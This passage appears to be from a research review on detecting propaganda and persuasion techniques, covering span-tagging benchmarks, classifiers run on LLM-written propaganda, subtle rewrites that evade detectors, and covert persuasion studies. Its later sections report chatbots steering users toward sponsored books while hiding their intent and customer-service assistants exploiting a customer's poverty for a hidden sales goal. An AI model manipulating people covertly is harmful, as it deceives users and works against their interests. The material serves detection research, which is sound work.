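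All the trained models in this table learned every task. After English-only training, the Arabic span score with tags was almost zero, and the score for naming Arabic techniques fell from 0.238 to 0.047. Most English training texts have no spans, so the model may have learned to mark very little. Arabic-only training improved the English span scores, and with tags it worked better than training on English. But it lowered the English yes-or-no score from 0.683 to 0.607, possibly because the model had learned to answer yes for most texts.

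Examples in the prompt also worked best when they were in the language of the test. Five Arabic examples raised Qwen's Arabic list score from 0.093 to 0.200, while five English ones raised it only to 0.107. A good English score is no evidence that a detector will work in Arabic. Training on both languages avoided the collapse and barely lowered the Arabic score.

### Reasoning before marking

A model might choose better spans if it explains why a phrase is persuasive before marking it. Asking for an explanation raised GPT-5's span score in Arabic but lowered it in English, and it lowered Gemini's in both languages. Reasoning mode raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 0.029 to 0.137 in Arabic with lists.

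Asking for explanations can also make a model report techniques that an article doesn't use. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain each technique it found in an article, its recall rose from 0.71 to 0.95, but its precision fell from 0.54 to 0.37. A model can find some reason to report almost any technique in a long article.

In October 2026, Afroz and colleagues described ReCoT, a method that improves the examples of reasoning in a prompt without changing the model. The model first writes its reasoning and predicted spans for every training article. It then tries each article again with the reasoning for two other articles as examples. If the new spans match the annotators' better, the new reasoning replaces the old, and the program becomes more likely to use it as an example. After 25 rounds, a few of the surviving examples go into the prompt for new articles.

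Whether ReCoT beats fine-tuning depends on the measure. These are the average scores over techniques for Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, on the Indian news articles that the team had annotated:

| Method | The team's own measure | Overlap-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.263 | 0.201 |
| One example | 0.318 | 0.244 |
| ReCoT | 0.364 | 0.277 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.412 | 0.210 |

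Afroz and colleagues treat fine-tuning as the upper limit and emphasise that ReCoT reaches 88% of it. But ReCoT scores well above fine-tuning on the overlap-adjusted measure. The team's own measure compares the wording of two spans but not their positions, so a prediction can earn credit for sharing words with a marked span elsewhere in the article. The overlap-adjusted score is more relevant for a detector that highlights text.

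ReCoT was less successful on the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, where it scored at most 0.120 on the overlap-adjusted measure, compared with 0.159 for a prompt with a single ordinary example. The Indian articles all concern two political events, so the examples in a prompt usually match the topic of the new article. The older corpus covers many subjects, so a prompt about the American military might include an example about plague in Madagascar. Afroz and colleagues think this mismatch explains the lower scores. If so, ReCoT would be better suited to a team following one event than to one monitoring general news.

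The explanations improved more than the spans did. Experts rated none of the initial explanations as good at keeping to the intended technique, but gave that rating to 83% of the refined ones. The experts were the dataset's own annotators and judged only 20 explanations from each stage. The remaining errors included flagging the words "unlawful" and "not legally correct" in a factual report, and missing a sarcastic remark that dismissed a promise of citizenship as "just a lollipop". A wrong span can come with a convincing explanation, so the explanation does not show that the span is right.

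Kmainasi and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct labels, had it write reasoning that led to them, and then fine-tuned Qwen on this reasoning. Over four tasks, including span detection, the resulting model averaged 0.441, compared with 0.505 for a model fine-tuned directly on the labels. The reasoning justified labels that GPT-5 already had, so learning to write it may not teach a model how to find the correct labels.

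## Detecting rhetorical techniques in propaganda written by language models

Almost all the scores so far come from human-written text. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, trained detectors on human-written news and ran them on articles by three language models. Their whole-article detector agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other. Their single-technique detectors did less well, and they flag whole sentences instead of words.

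### Phrases and sentences

The team first tried to find the phrases that use six common techniques in the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, and got an F1 of 0.30. They then trained six classifiers, one per technique, to detect whether a sentence uses that technique, and the average F1 rose to 0.82.

These are different tasks, so the rise doesn't mean the team got better at finding persuasive words. In "The council's reckless scheme will bleed families dry", a phrase detector has to return "reckless" and "bleed families dry" with roughly the right boundaries. A sentence detector only has to label the sentence as containing loaded language. That label would be correct even if the detector missed "bleed families dry" or relied on the word "council's".

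Two of the same researchers had earlier asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to find phrases using the same six techniques in the same corpus (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025, *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*). GPT-4 had the best average F1, 0.16. The paper contrasts this with 0.67 for ApplicaAI's system from the 2020 competition, but that score almost certainly comes from the part of the competition that gave systems the correct spans. The 0.30 is therefore a fairer guide to how well a trained model does on unmarked text.

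Sentence scores were also higher than phrase scores in the 2019 competition, whose test data kept their natural proportions. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019) reports that the best system scored 0.63 for recognising sentences with any of eighteen techniques. The score of 0.82 for a single technique is far higher, even though a single technique is rarer and should be harder to detect with good precision.

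The likely explanation is that the test sentences were balanced. Most sentences in the corpus don't use a given technique, so Jose and colleagues discarded many of the sentences without it, a step called undersampling. This is a sensible way to train a classifier, but in a test it removes most of the opportunities for false alarms and so raises precision. The team doesn't state whether it undersampled the test sentences too.

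The reported scores suggest that it did, because precision and recall are almost equal for all six techniques, as expected with about as many positive as negative sentences. For name calling, the precision is 0.86, the recall 0.85 and the F1 0.84. The F1 of a single class always lies between its precision and recall, so these figures must be averages over the "yes" and "no" answers, which means they also reflect how well the classifiers recognise harmless sentences.

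A rough calculation shows how much balancing could matter for flag-waving, which means playing on national or group feeling to promote an action or idea. Suppose the flag-waving classifier correctly labels 91% of the sentences that use the technique and 91% of those that don't. The original corpus has 330 flag-waving spans in 21,230 sentences, so about 155 of every 10,000 sentences would use the technique. The classifier would find 141 of them and wrongly flag 886 others, giving it a precision of 0.14 and an F1 of 0.24.

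| Technique | Reported F1 | Approximate share of corpus sentences | Calculated F1 at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.80 | 12% | 0.49 |
| Name calling | 0.84 | 6% | 0.41 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.78 | 3% | 0.16 |
| Doubt | 0.76 | 3% | 0.14 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.79 | 2% | 0.11 |
| Flag-waving | 0.92 | 2% | 0.24 |

The calculated scores average 0.26, below the 0.30 for phrases. Real scores could be higher, because Jose and colleagues counted a sentence in the machine-written articles only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.90, which prevents many false alarms. They don't report the classifiers' precision at that threshold on ordinary news.

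### Whole articles by three models

To get material for the detectors, the team used a small OpenAI model to summarise the main claim of each of 1,000 human-written news articles. Many of the claims are unexciting. One is that Bahrain is ready to welcome more Filipino workers. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3 then wrote articles based on these claims.

One prompt asked for propaganda with an extreme viewpoint, selected facts, and a passionate, urgent tone. The other asked for a neutral article without emotionally charged language. Several other models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the first prompt, so the study covers only models that complied. The three models studied date from 2024 or early 2025.

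The detector for whole articles flagged these shares as propaganda:

| Model | Articles requested as propaganda | Articles requested as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

The numbers in the last column would be false alarm rates only if the models had always followed the prompt. A model can fail to write propaganda when prompted to, or can include some in an article that should have been neutral.

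Three people from the research group, two of them authors of the paper, therefore read 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detector's results. One read all 200 and the others read 100 each. The detector had flagged 85 articles as propaganda. The first reader agreed on 72 of these, and the other two agreed on 82 between them. Among the 115 articles the detector had not flagged, the first reader found no propaganda and the others found one case each. Kappa was 0.85 and 0.81 between the readers, and ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 between the detector and each reader.

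If the sample resembled the full collection, about 20 of the 115 unflagged articles came from the propaganda prompt. The readers didn't regard those as propaganda either, so Llama probably hadn't followed its instructions in most of the 23% of its propaganda-prompt articles that weren't flagged.

The 14.4% is harder to interpret. By the same reasoning, about 15 of the 85 flagged articles came from the neutral prompt. The first reader rejected 13 flagged articles and the other two rejected only 3, so the readers disagreed about whether such articles were false alarms. Nobody checked the articles by GPT-4o or Mistral in this way, so Mistral's 24.5% could reflect slanted writing, false alarms or both.

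Jose and colleagues examined whether some neutral articles were flagged because they contained more rhetorical techniques. Llama's flagged neutral articles averaged 2.6 techniques, and its unflagged ones averaged 2.2. The team suggests that a few extra techniques can get a borderline article flagged. But Llama's propaganda averaged 24.1 techniques per article in a later test, so 2.6 is still very close to neutral writing. For Mistral, the difference in the number of techniques between flagged and unflagged articles wasn't statistically significant. Something other than the number of techniques probably triggered many of these flags.

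On human-written test articles, the same detector had an F1 of 0.98, but this score may be too high because an article's source largely predicts its label. The team combined the Propaganda Techniques Corpus with QProp, a larger news collection, after checking 500 QProp articles by hand. The Propaganda Techniques Corpus supplied 350 of the 485 propaganda articles, while QProp supplied 346 of the 359 others. A rule that ignored the text and labeled every article from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus as propaganda and every QProp article as neutral would have an F1 of 0.83.

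Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, describe a similar risk with labels based on news outlets, which can lead a model to recognise an article's source instead of its propaganda. This is less worrying here because the detector agreed with human readers on Llama's articles, which came from neither collection. But that check was easy because the two prompts asked for opposite extremes of style, so it can't show how the detector would handle a model told to persuade subtly.

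### Counting techniques in Llama's articles

The three readers also marked phrases that used any of the six techniques. The team compared the readers' and classifiers' counts of each technique in each article. It sorted the counts into five categories (0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more) and calculated a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more than small ones.

| Technique | Readers with each other | Classifier with readers |
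|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Name calling | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

For loaded language, the classifier agreed with the readers as well as they agreed with each other. For fear and flag-waving, the readers agreed well with each other but the classifier did clearly worse, so the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain its poorer performance.

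The classifier for doubt was so unreliable that Jose and colleagues dropped the technique from the rest of the study. It mainly flagged questions, such as "Did they even really deploy the thing?", and had trouble recognising doubt in statements. It had apparently learned to associate doubt with questions, which works on many sentences in the corpus, where its F1 was 0.76. But its agreement with one reader of Llama's articles was only 0.03.

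Flag-waving shows a milder version of the same problem. It had the highest F1 on the corpus (0.92) but only moderate agreement on Llama's articles. Loaded language had a middling F1 but the best agreement. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but the change in ranking suggests that F1 on human-written news is a poor guide to which techniques a detector will handle well in machine-written text.

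Even the good result for loaded language is only weak evidence that the classifier can find the loaded words. If a reader marks three phrases in the first paragraph of an article and the classifier flags three different sentences in the last, both counts are 3, so the two agree perfectly. They also agree perfectly if the reader counts 4 loaded phrases and the classifier counts 15, because both counts fall into the top category. The sample mixed fiery articles with neutral ones, so a classifier could get a fair kappa largely by telling the two kinds apart.

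The team also writes that its detector can "reliably catch 68%" of the propaganda instances in the corpus. This figure matches the share of labelled spans that use the five remaining techniques, but the classifiers miss some of those. At the recall from the team's own test, they would catch about 56% of all instances, and fewer with the stricter threshold.

### False alarms and the context they need

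Jose and colleagues read through flagged sentences and describe typical mistakes, but don't count them. Several of their examples look like extracts from human-written news. The examples show what leads the classifiers to make mistakes, but not how often they make them in text written by a language model.

In one example, the classifier flagged name calling in a report that football fans had called a goalkeeper "useless" after a match. The quotation marks and the attribution to the fans show that the reporter was only relaying their insult. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes this as the distinction between using words and mentioning them. A system that ignores this distinction may also flag people who repeat a hateful or false claim to rebut it.

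Hua (2019), in *Understanding BERT Performance in Propaganda Analysis*, had found the same weakness in a sentence detector trained on this corpus. Turning a sentence into a quotation didn't change the detector's answer, and words such as "devastating", "vile" and "pathetic" got high propaganda scores on their own. The detector gave the headline of a Washington Post opinion piece, "Devastating news for America's intelligence", a 0.85 probability of being propaganda. A simple classifier that used scores from a tool for spotting online abuse reached an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.66 for the fine-tuned detector. A classifier can apparently get much of its score on these sentences by detecting harsh words.

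The training labels encourage this behaviour. In an example that Da San Martino and colleagues give from the corpus, annotators marked "BUILD THE WALL!" as a slogan in a report that Donald Trump had tweeted it. A classifier trained on such labels is unlikely to learn to treat quotations differently. Whether flagging a quotation is a mistake depends on the purpose. Someone studying politicians' rhetoric would want the slogan marked, preferably with the speaker's name. But to judge whether a language model is writing propaganda, a reader would need to know whether the article endorses the quotation, which can depend on the surrounding paragraphs.

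In another false alarm, the classifier for loaded language flagged a report that raw sugar prices were "languishing at multi-year lows". The phrase is standard in market reports, although "languishing" suggests suffering. To avoid this error, the classifier would need context that indicates the kind of article, and a few neighbouring sentences about harvests and exports might be enough.

The flag-waving classifier responds to phrases such as "our community" wherever they occur. It flagged a message from someone who was thankful to be safe and "praying for our state" after an earthquake. The message doesn't use the writer's attachment to their state to promote anything, so it doesn't fit the definition of flag-waving. The same phrase could be part of an appeal to group loyalty if the writer went on to ask readers to re-elect the governor who had led the rescue.

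The fear classifier had trouble with factual reports of danger. One flagged sentence described people wondering, after an earthquake in Anchorage, how long it would be before a major one struck the west coast. To judge that sentence, a detector would have to check whether the article uses the danger to win support for something. Judging whether the warning is proportionate would also require evidence about earthquakes.

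Annotators don't normally supply that evidence. For a later collection, Piskorski and colleagues forbade annotators to use outside knowledge when deciding whether a passage contains a technique, and noted that a true claim can contain one. Separating persuasion from fact-checking makes the labels more consistent, but a detector can't learn from them to distinguish a justified warning from scaremongering when the two have the same wording.

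The exaggeration classifier flagged a statement that Pennsylvania's electoral map was considered one of the most gerrymandered, meaning its boundaries unfairly favoured one party. Determining whether that was an exaggeration would require comparing the map with other states' maps.

Giving the classifiers whole paragraphs would probably help with the sugar prices and the prayer, but it wouldn't be enough for the electoral map. The goalkeeper sentence already contained the information the classifier needed.

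### Do language models use these techniques more than people?

The team used the five remaining classifiers to compare propaganda by people and by models. The table shows how often each technique occurred in the models' propaganda, relative to the human-written articles:

| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | more | more | more |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | more | more | more |
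| Flag-waving | 3 times as often | more | more |
| Appeal to fear | 4 times as often | no clear difference | twice as often |
| Name calling | no clear difference | a third as often | about half as often |

In neutral articles, all three models used loaded language, name calling and exaggeration less than people did. Even in these articles, Llama and Mistral used flag-waving more than people did. There was no clear difference in appeals to fear.

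These comparisons assume that the classifiers make similar mistakes on human-written and machine-written text. Suppose people and a model both use flag-waving in 10 of every 100 sentences, and the classifier finds 6 of the 10 in each case. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2 human sentences and 10 of the model's, because the model writes "our community" more often. The counts are then 8 and 16, so the model would seem to use flag-waving twice as often as people when the rates are equal.

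Technique classifiers probably make errors at different rates on human-written and machine-written articles. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that machine-written text differs from human text mainly in its concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity. A classifier could recognise a model's conventional phrases more easily than a human writer's inventive insults, but it could also raise more false alarms on those conventional phrases. The direction of the bias is unknown, because Jose and colleagues didn't measure the classifiers' errors separately on the two kinds of article.

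A high F1 doesn't solve this problem. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) concludes from simulations that reporting F1 gives researchers little protection against biased results. It also finds that even a weak classifier can be useful if researchers label a suitable sample by hand and correct for the classifier's errors. The three readers could mark techniques in human-written articles and in articles by each model, without knowing who wrote what. Their counts could then be compared directly and used to correct the classifiers' counts for the remaining articles.

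The prompts also made some of these findings more likely. The team instructed the models to be extreme, urgent and assertive, so it isn't surprising that they used more loaded language and exaggeration than human writers, who had no such instructions. A milder prompt might have reversed the result. Another weakness is that the team used its document detector to decide which human articles counted as propaganda, so the choice of articles depended on the detector's criteria.

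Some of these comparisons are more trustworthy than others. The result for loaded language comes from the most reliable classifier, although the prompt may explain it. The classifier's mistakes would have to be very unequal to produce all of GPT-4o's fourfold use of fear. The flag-waving result is weaker, because phrases such as "our state" are known to cause false alarms. The difference between a model's propaganda and its neutral writing is much better supported, because it is very large and readers could see it too.

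### Measuring a remedy with the same detectors

Jose and colleagues also used their detectors to test whether further training could stop Llama from writing propaganda. They trained one version to imitate neutral articles, using supervised fine-tuning, and two others to prefer the neutral article in pairs about the same claim, using DPO and ORPO. They then asked each version to write propaganda on 250 new claims.

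| Version of Llama 3.1 | Flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The document detector had labelled the human-written articles used in this training, so the new versions learned partly from its judgments and could be expected to do well on it. As an independent check, two readers examined 50 articles from the ORPO version without knowing the detector's answers. One found a single case of propaganda and the other found none, which supports the conclusion that the training worked.

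The check also suggests that the detector became less precise. If these 50 articles were a typical sample, the detector would have flagged about 5 of them at a rate of 10%. The readers found at most one, so most of the flags would have been false alarms. In the earlier sample of 200 articles, where propaganda was common, even the strictest reader accepted 85% of the flags.

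## Detecting persuasion that a language model has made subtle

Jose and colleagues asked their models for extreme and urgent propaganda, but someone who wanted to influence readers without being noticed would ask for something subtler. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite persuasive passages to make the persuasion harder to spot, then tested whether language models could still detect it. One detector, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, found about 72% of the persuasive news passages that people had written, but only about 31% of the subtle rewrites. The detectors judged whole passages, so the results are only indirect evidence about word-level detectors.

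### How the team made the passages

The collection, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 machine-written passages in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. Each is based on a human-written passage labeled as persuasive in an earlier dataset. The English originals are 500 passages from news articles, 500 posts on X by diplomats and officials, and 500 arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds. The originals in the other languages come from news.

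Four models each wrote four new versions of every original passage: GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Version | What the model started from | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The original passage | Keep the meaning and the level of persuasion |
| Subtle rewrite | The original passage | Keep the meaning and techniques, but make the persuasion harder to detect |
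| Intensified rewrite | The original passage | Keep the meaning and techniques, but persuade more strongly |
| Free writing | A neutral one-sentence summary | Write a short persuasive text |

The same four models then acted as detectors, answering yes or no for each passage. They received a definition of persuasion and a list of six broad types, such as attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, but no labelled examples. They were instructed to be conservative and to answer no when unsure. Subtle rewrites are borderline cases by design, so with a more neutral question the models would probably have detected more of them but also raised more false alarms.

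### Scores on news passages

The table gives the F1 scores on English news. The scores for machine-written passages are averages over the four writing models.

| Detector | Human-written | Paraphrase | Subtle | Intensified | Free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.740 | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.815 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.458 | 0.811 | 0.874 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.645 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
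| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.652 | 0.795 | 0.812 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed the scores, so persuasion does not become hard to detect just because a model wrote the text. The instructions given to the writing model matter much more. The pattern was the same in the other five languages, where GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 0.42 and 0.46 on subtle rewrites and between 0.90 and 0.94 on free writing.

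Modzelewski and colleagues report F1 without precision or recall, but the design of the test makes it possible to work them out. Every English news test combined 500 persuasive passages with the same 500 non-persuasive ones, which people had written. A detector's number of false alarms (FP) is therefore the same in every column. If it finds TP of the 500 persuasive passages, its F1 for the persuasive class is

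F1 = 2 × TP / (TP + FP + 500)

GPT-4.1 Mini had the same score, 0.8969, on free writing from three different models. The simplest explanation is that it found all 500 passages each time, which by the F1 formula implies 115 false alarms. With the same number of false alarms, its score of 0.7398 on human-written passages means that it found 361 of them. The other news scores also correspond to whole numbers of passages, which is good evidence that the reported F1 is for the persuasive class.

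| Detector | Non-persuasive passages flagged | Human-written persuasion found | Subtle rewrites found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

Gemini's F1 fell least on subtle rewrites, partly because Gemini flags passages readily, including nearly half of the non-persuasive ones. It also distinguished subtle rewrites from non-persuasive passages better than GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama did. On human-written text, all four detectors flagged persuasive passages more often than non-persuasive ones, by 42 to 49 percentage points. On subtle rewrites, that margin was about 30 points for Gemma and 25 for Gemini, but less than 10 for GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama. A newsroom using GPT-4.1 Mini this way would flag subtle propaganda only slightly more often than ordinary news.

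GPT-4.1 Mini detected 26% of Gemma's subtle rewrites and 29% of its own. For intensified rewrites, it detected 93% of Gemma's and 76% of its own. Gemma apparently changed the persuasive wording more than GPT-4.1 Mini did, both when making it subtler and when intensifying it.

### The score for always answering yes

When half the passages are persuasive, a detector that labels every passage persuasive has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. The scores of 0.74 to 0.76 on human-written news are only about 0.07 to 0.09 above this baseline, and all four scores on subtle rewrites are below it.

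A detector can score below 0.667 and still do better than guessing, because F1 penalises detectors that flag few passages. In the subtle test, GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 27% of all the passages. Flagging 27% at random would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.27 and an F1 of 0.35, which is slightly below GPT-4.1 Mini's 0.403.

On the human-written ChangeMyView arguments, the four detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.67. The same calculation suggests that they flagged 80% to 95% of the "non-persuasive" arguments, and that none flagged the persuasive ones as much as 4 percentage points more often.

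The cause may be the labels in Persuaficial. Users of the forum can mark a comment that changed their view, and researchers often treat these marks as a sign of persuasiveness (Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues, 2025, *AI Argues Differently*). If the labels come from such marks, the "non-persuasive" arguments are failed attempts at persuasion, and a detector that looks for persuasive writing would be right to flag them.

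An F1 score below the baseline is only a warning sign, because F1 alone doesn't show how well a detector tells persuasive passages from others. The German sample has 580 persuasive and 420 non-persuasive passages, so always answering yes would score 0.73. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.72 on the human-written German passages, but it discriminated fairly well, flagging about 63% of the persuasive ones and only 17% of the others.

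### How the wording changes

The team compared the 1,500 English originals with their machine-written versions using a program that measures 196 features of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. For each feature, they report Cohen's d, an effect size calculated here as the average change from the original divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A value of 0 means no average change, and a negative value means the feature became less common.

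GPT-4.1 Mini's intensified rewrites used more adjectives (d = 0.52), superlative adverbs such as "most" (0.50) and comparative adverbs such as "more" (0.49). Its subtle rewrites used "might" more often (0.45) and "you" less often (−0.40), and more of their words were in statements (0.47) rather than questions, commands or exclamations. In free writing, all four models used more commands than people did (0.60 to 1.25), which may be one reason the detectors found nearly all of these passages.

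Some of these changes come from the writing model's habits rather than the instruction. Gemma used more superlative adverbs than the human writers even when it only paraphrased (0.39), and intensifying raised the effect only to 0.44. The increase in "might" seems specific to subtle rewriting, since it isn't among the twenty largest changes in any model's paraphrases. But it is also missing from the top twenty for Llama's subtle rewrites. The published tables for Gemma's and Gemini's subtle rewrites are identical to the last decimal, presumably because of a copying mistake, so the evidence for "might" comes from GPT-4.1 Mini and only one of those two models.

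Llama used "our" more in free writing than people did (0.60), a habit that could set off false alarms for flag-waving.

Machine-written passages also tended to have a more varied vocabulary, less repetition and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". Dönmez and colleagues, however, found a less varied vocabulary in replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models than in human replies on ChangeMyView. The results may differ because those models were older and wrote their replies from scratch. Text length may also matter, because common words recur more often in a longer text and make its vocabulary look less varied. The machine-written replies in that study were also more positive than the human ones and used more words associated with trust and anticipation.

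*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) summarises earlier research that found other differences between models and people. Models appealed to logic more often and used more complex grammar and more moral language, while people relied more on expressions of support and trust. The mixed findings suggest that models have no single persuasive style that a detector could learn once and apply everywhere.

Making persuasion subtle can make it easier to detect that a machine wrote the text. Modzelewski and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the measured features to tell GPT-4.1 Mini's persuasive passages from the human originals. The best accuracy was 76% for paraphrases, 87% for subtle rewrites and 98% for free writing. However, the subtle rewrites were much harder than the paraphrases to recognise as persuasive.

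### Cues that a word-level detector would lose

The sentence about the council shows what these changes could mean for highlighting. These two rewrites are invented, but they follow the patterns in the data:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The council's reckless scheme will bleed families dry. |
| Intensified | The council's most reckless scheme yet will bleed hard-working families completely dry. |
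| Subtle | Some residents note that the council's plan might add to the pressure on household budgets. |

The intensified sentence keeps every phrase that a tagger could mark and adds a few more. The subtle one drops "reckless", "scheme" and "bleed families dry". That leaves "might" and "some residents note" as possible cues, but careful reporters use them too.

The subtle sentence can still turn readers against the plan if the article never mentions what the plan would achieve. This omission is called card stacking, and the Propaganda Techniques Corpus and ProBel both left it out. Straw man arguments and blaming a single cause can also be written in calm language. Kmainasi and colleagues' model almost never detected either of these, and it did best on loaded language. Subtle rewriting would tend to remove loaded language, so the persuasion that remains would tend to be of the kinds that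 detectors handle worst.

Nobody has marked spans in Persuaficial, so it can't be used to measure the size of this effect. A direct test would have annotators mark the techniques in each original and its subtle rewrite, without knowing which was which, and then run a tagger on both. If the annotators found nothing to mark in a rewrite, a tagger that returned nothing would be correct. The persuasion would then go undetected because the list of techniques doesn't cover it, which a better tagger would not fix.

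### Whether a subtle rewrite still persuades

The invented subtle sentence also makes a weaker claim than the original, since a warning that pressure might grow is less alarming than a warning that families will be bled dry. Subtle rewrites may be less persuasive, in which case a detector that finds no persuasion in them would often be right.

The team had two trained annotators check 400 of its English texts. A text passed only if both agreed that it kept the facts, contained persuasion and followed the instructions given to the model. The pass rate was 88.2% overall and 97.7% on the criteria that concern persuasion. Most failures involved small factual changes.

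Modzelewski and colleagues don't give separate results for the subtle rewrites, but only about nine texts in their sample failed on persuasion. If a quarter of the sample, or 100 texts, were subtle rewrites, about 91 of them would have passed even if they included all nine failures. GPT-4.1 Mini missed more than two thirds of the subtle news rewrites, so most of its misses were probably errors by the annotators' standard.

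That standard was low, however, because a text passed if it contained any persuasive element, and a statement with a supporting reason could count. The annotators also compared each text with its instructions, so they knew that it was supposed to persuade. They might have found some persuasion in many of the passages that the test treated as non-persuasive. Most importantly, they did not compare the strength of the persuasion with that of the original. The check is therefore good evidence that subtle rewrites still contain persuasion, but it doesn't measure how much they lost.

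Experiments by Pauli and colleagues suggest that the loss is real. When they told a model to make a text less persuasive, annotators usually judged the original more persuasive, and this held for every model and every source. When they told a model to make a text more persuasive, the annotators' choices matched the instruction less often, and on ChangeMyView they did not match it at all. The older models in that study could therefore tone down persuasive language more reliably than they could strengthen it.

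This evidence doesn't quite answer the objection, because the annotators judged the language and would also have given a low rating to a text that hid its persuasion well. To tell whether persuasion was hidden or lost, researchers have to measure what readers do.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied persuasion by chatbots with 2,012 people who each chose an e-book. They designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

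| What the chatbot did | Participants who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Persuaded people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Persuaded people while hiding its intent | 40.7% |

Active persuasion added 34 percentage points to the rate for placement alone, and hidden persuasion added 14. Hiding the persuasion therefore removed about 60% of its effect, even though few participants noticed the steering. The researchers tested active and hidden persuasion a few weeks apart, on separately recruited groups, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The objection is partly right, since persuasion that a model has made subtle can be weaker, but it can still influence many people. It is uncertain how far these figures apply to rewritten news, because a conversation about books gives a model more ways to influence someone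 than a single passage does.

The chatbots' methods would be hard to highlight in the text. The best predictors that someone would choose a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. These are correlations, since each model selected its own tactics during the conversation. A remark such as "some readers find the middle slow" contains no loaded words and may be true. It becomes part of the persuasion only because the sponsored book gets no such caveat.

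The researchers found the bias by comparing descriptions with each other. On average, a sponsored book's description was longer than those of the other books, by 67 words under open persuasion and 29 words under hidden persuasion. A program that compares how a model describes different options could use this difference, but one that looks for persuasive words in each description would miss it.

Hedging can also weaken persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" partly accounted for Claude's advantage over human persuaders. Replacing them with "might" would presumably reduce that advantage. In the bookshop, hedging helped because the chatbots hedged about the competing books. The effect of a word like "might" depends on which claim it weakens, so a detector can't treat the word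 itself as a sign of persuasion or of honesty.

### A later test with newer models

The models in Persuaficial date from late 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models may be better at detecting subtle persuasion, but they may also be better at writing it.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues tested whether a detector could distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from replies that pushed the same option in other ways. They gave customer service assistants a sales goal that the customer could not see, and wrote customer messages that revealed a vulnerability. In one example, an airline passenger who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the assistant used the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

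DeBERTa, a small model that the team fine-tuned on such replies, was right 83% of the time when it read both the customer's message and the reply. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had no training on the task, were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zero-shot detection was still unreliable with these newer models, although both are smaller than their makers' strongest models.

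The way the team phrased the question may have limited how well general-purpose models did. The reference labels came from two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which assessed the replies sentence by sentence and were given the option the assistant was supposed to promote. Where the human annotators agreed with each other, the labels the two models agreed on matched theirs for 96% of replies. A general-purpose model might therefore do better when asked about each sentence and told what the writer might want than when asked a single question about the whole text, but nobody has tested this on Persuaficial.

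Some assistants also had instructions to hide the goal and sound like a neutral adviser. This hardly affected the fine-tuned detectors, even though they were trained only on replies by assistants without that instruction. They scored an exploitative push higher than a non-exploitative one about 90% of the time, whether or not the assistant was hiding its goal.

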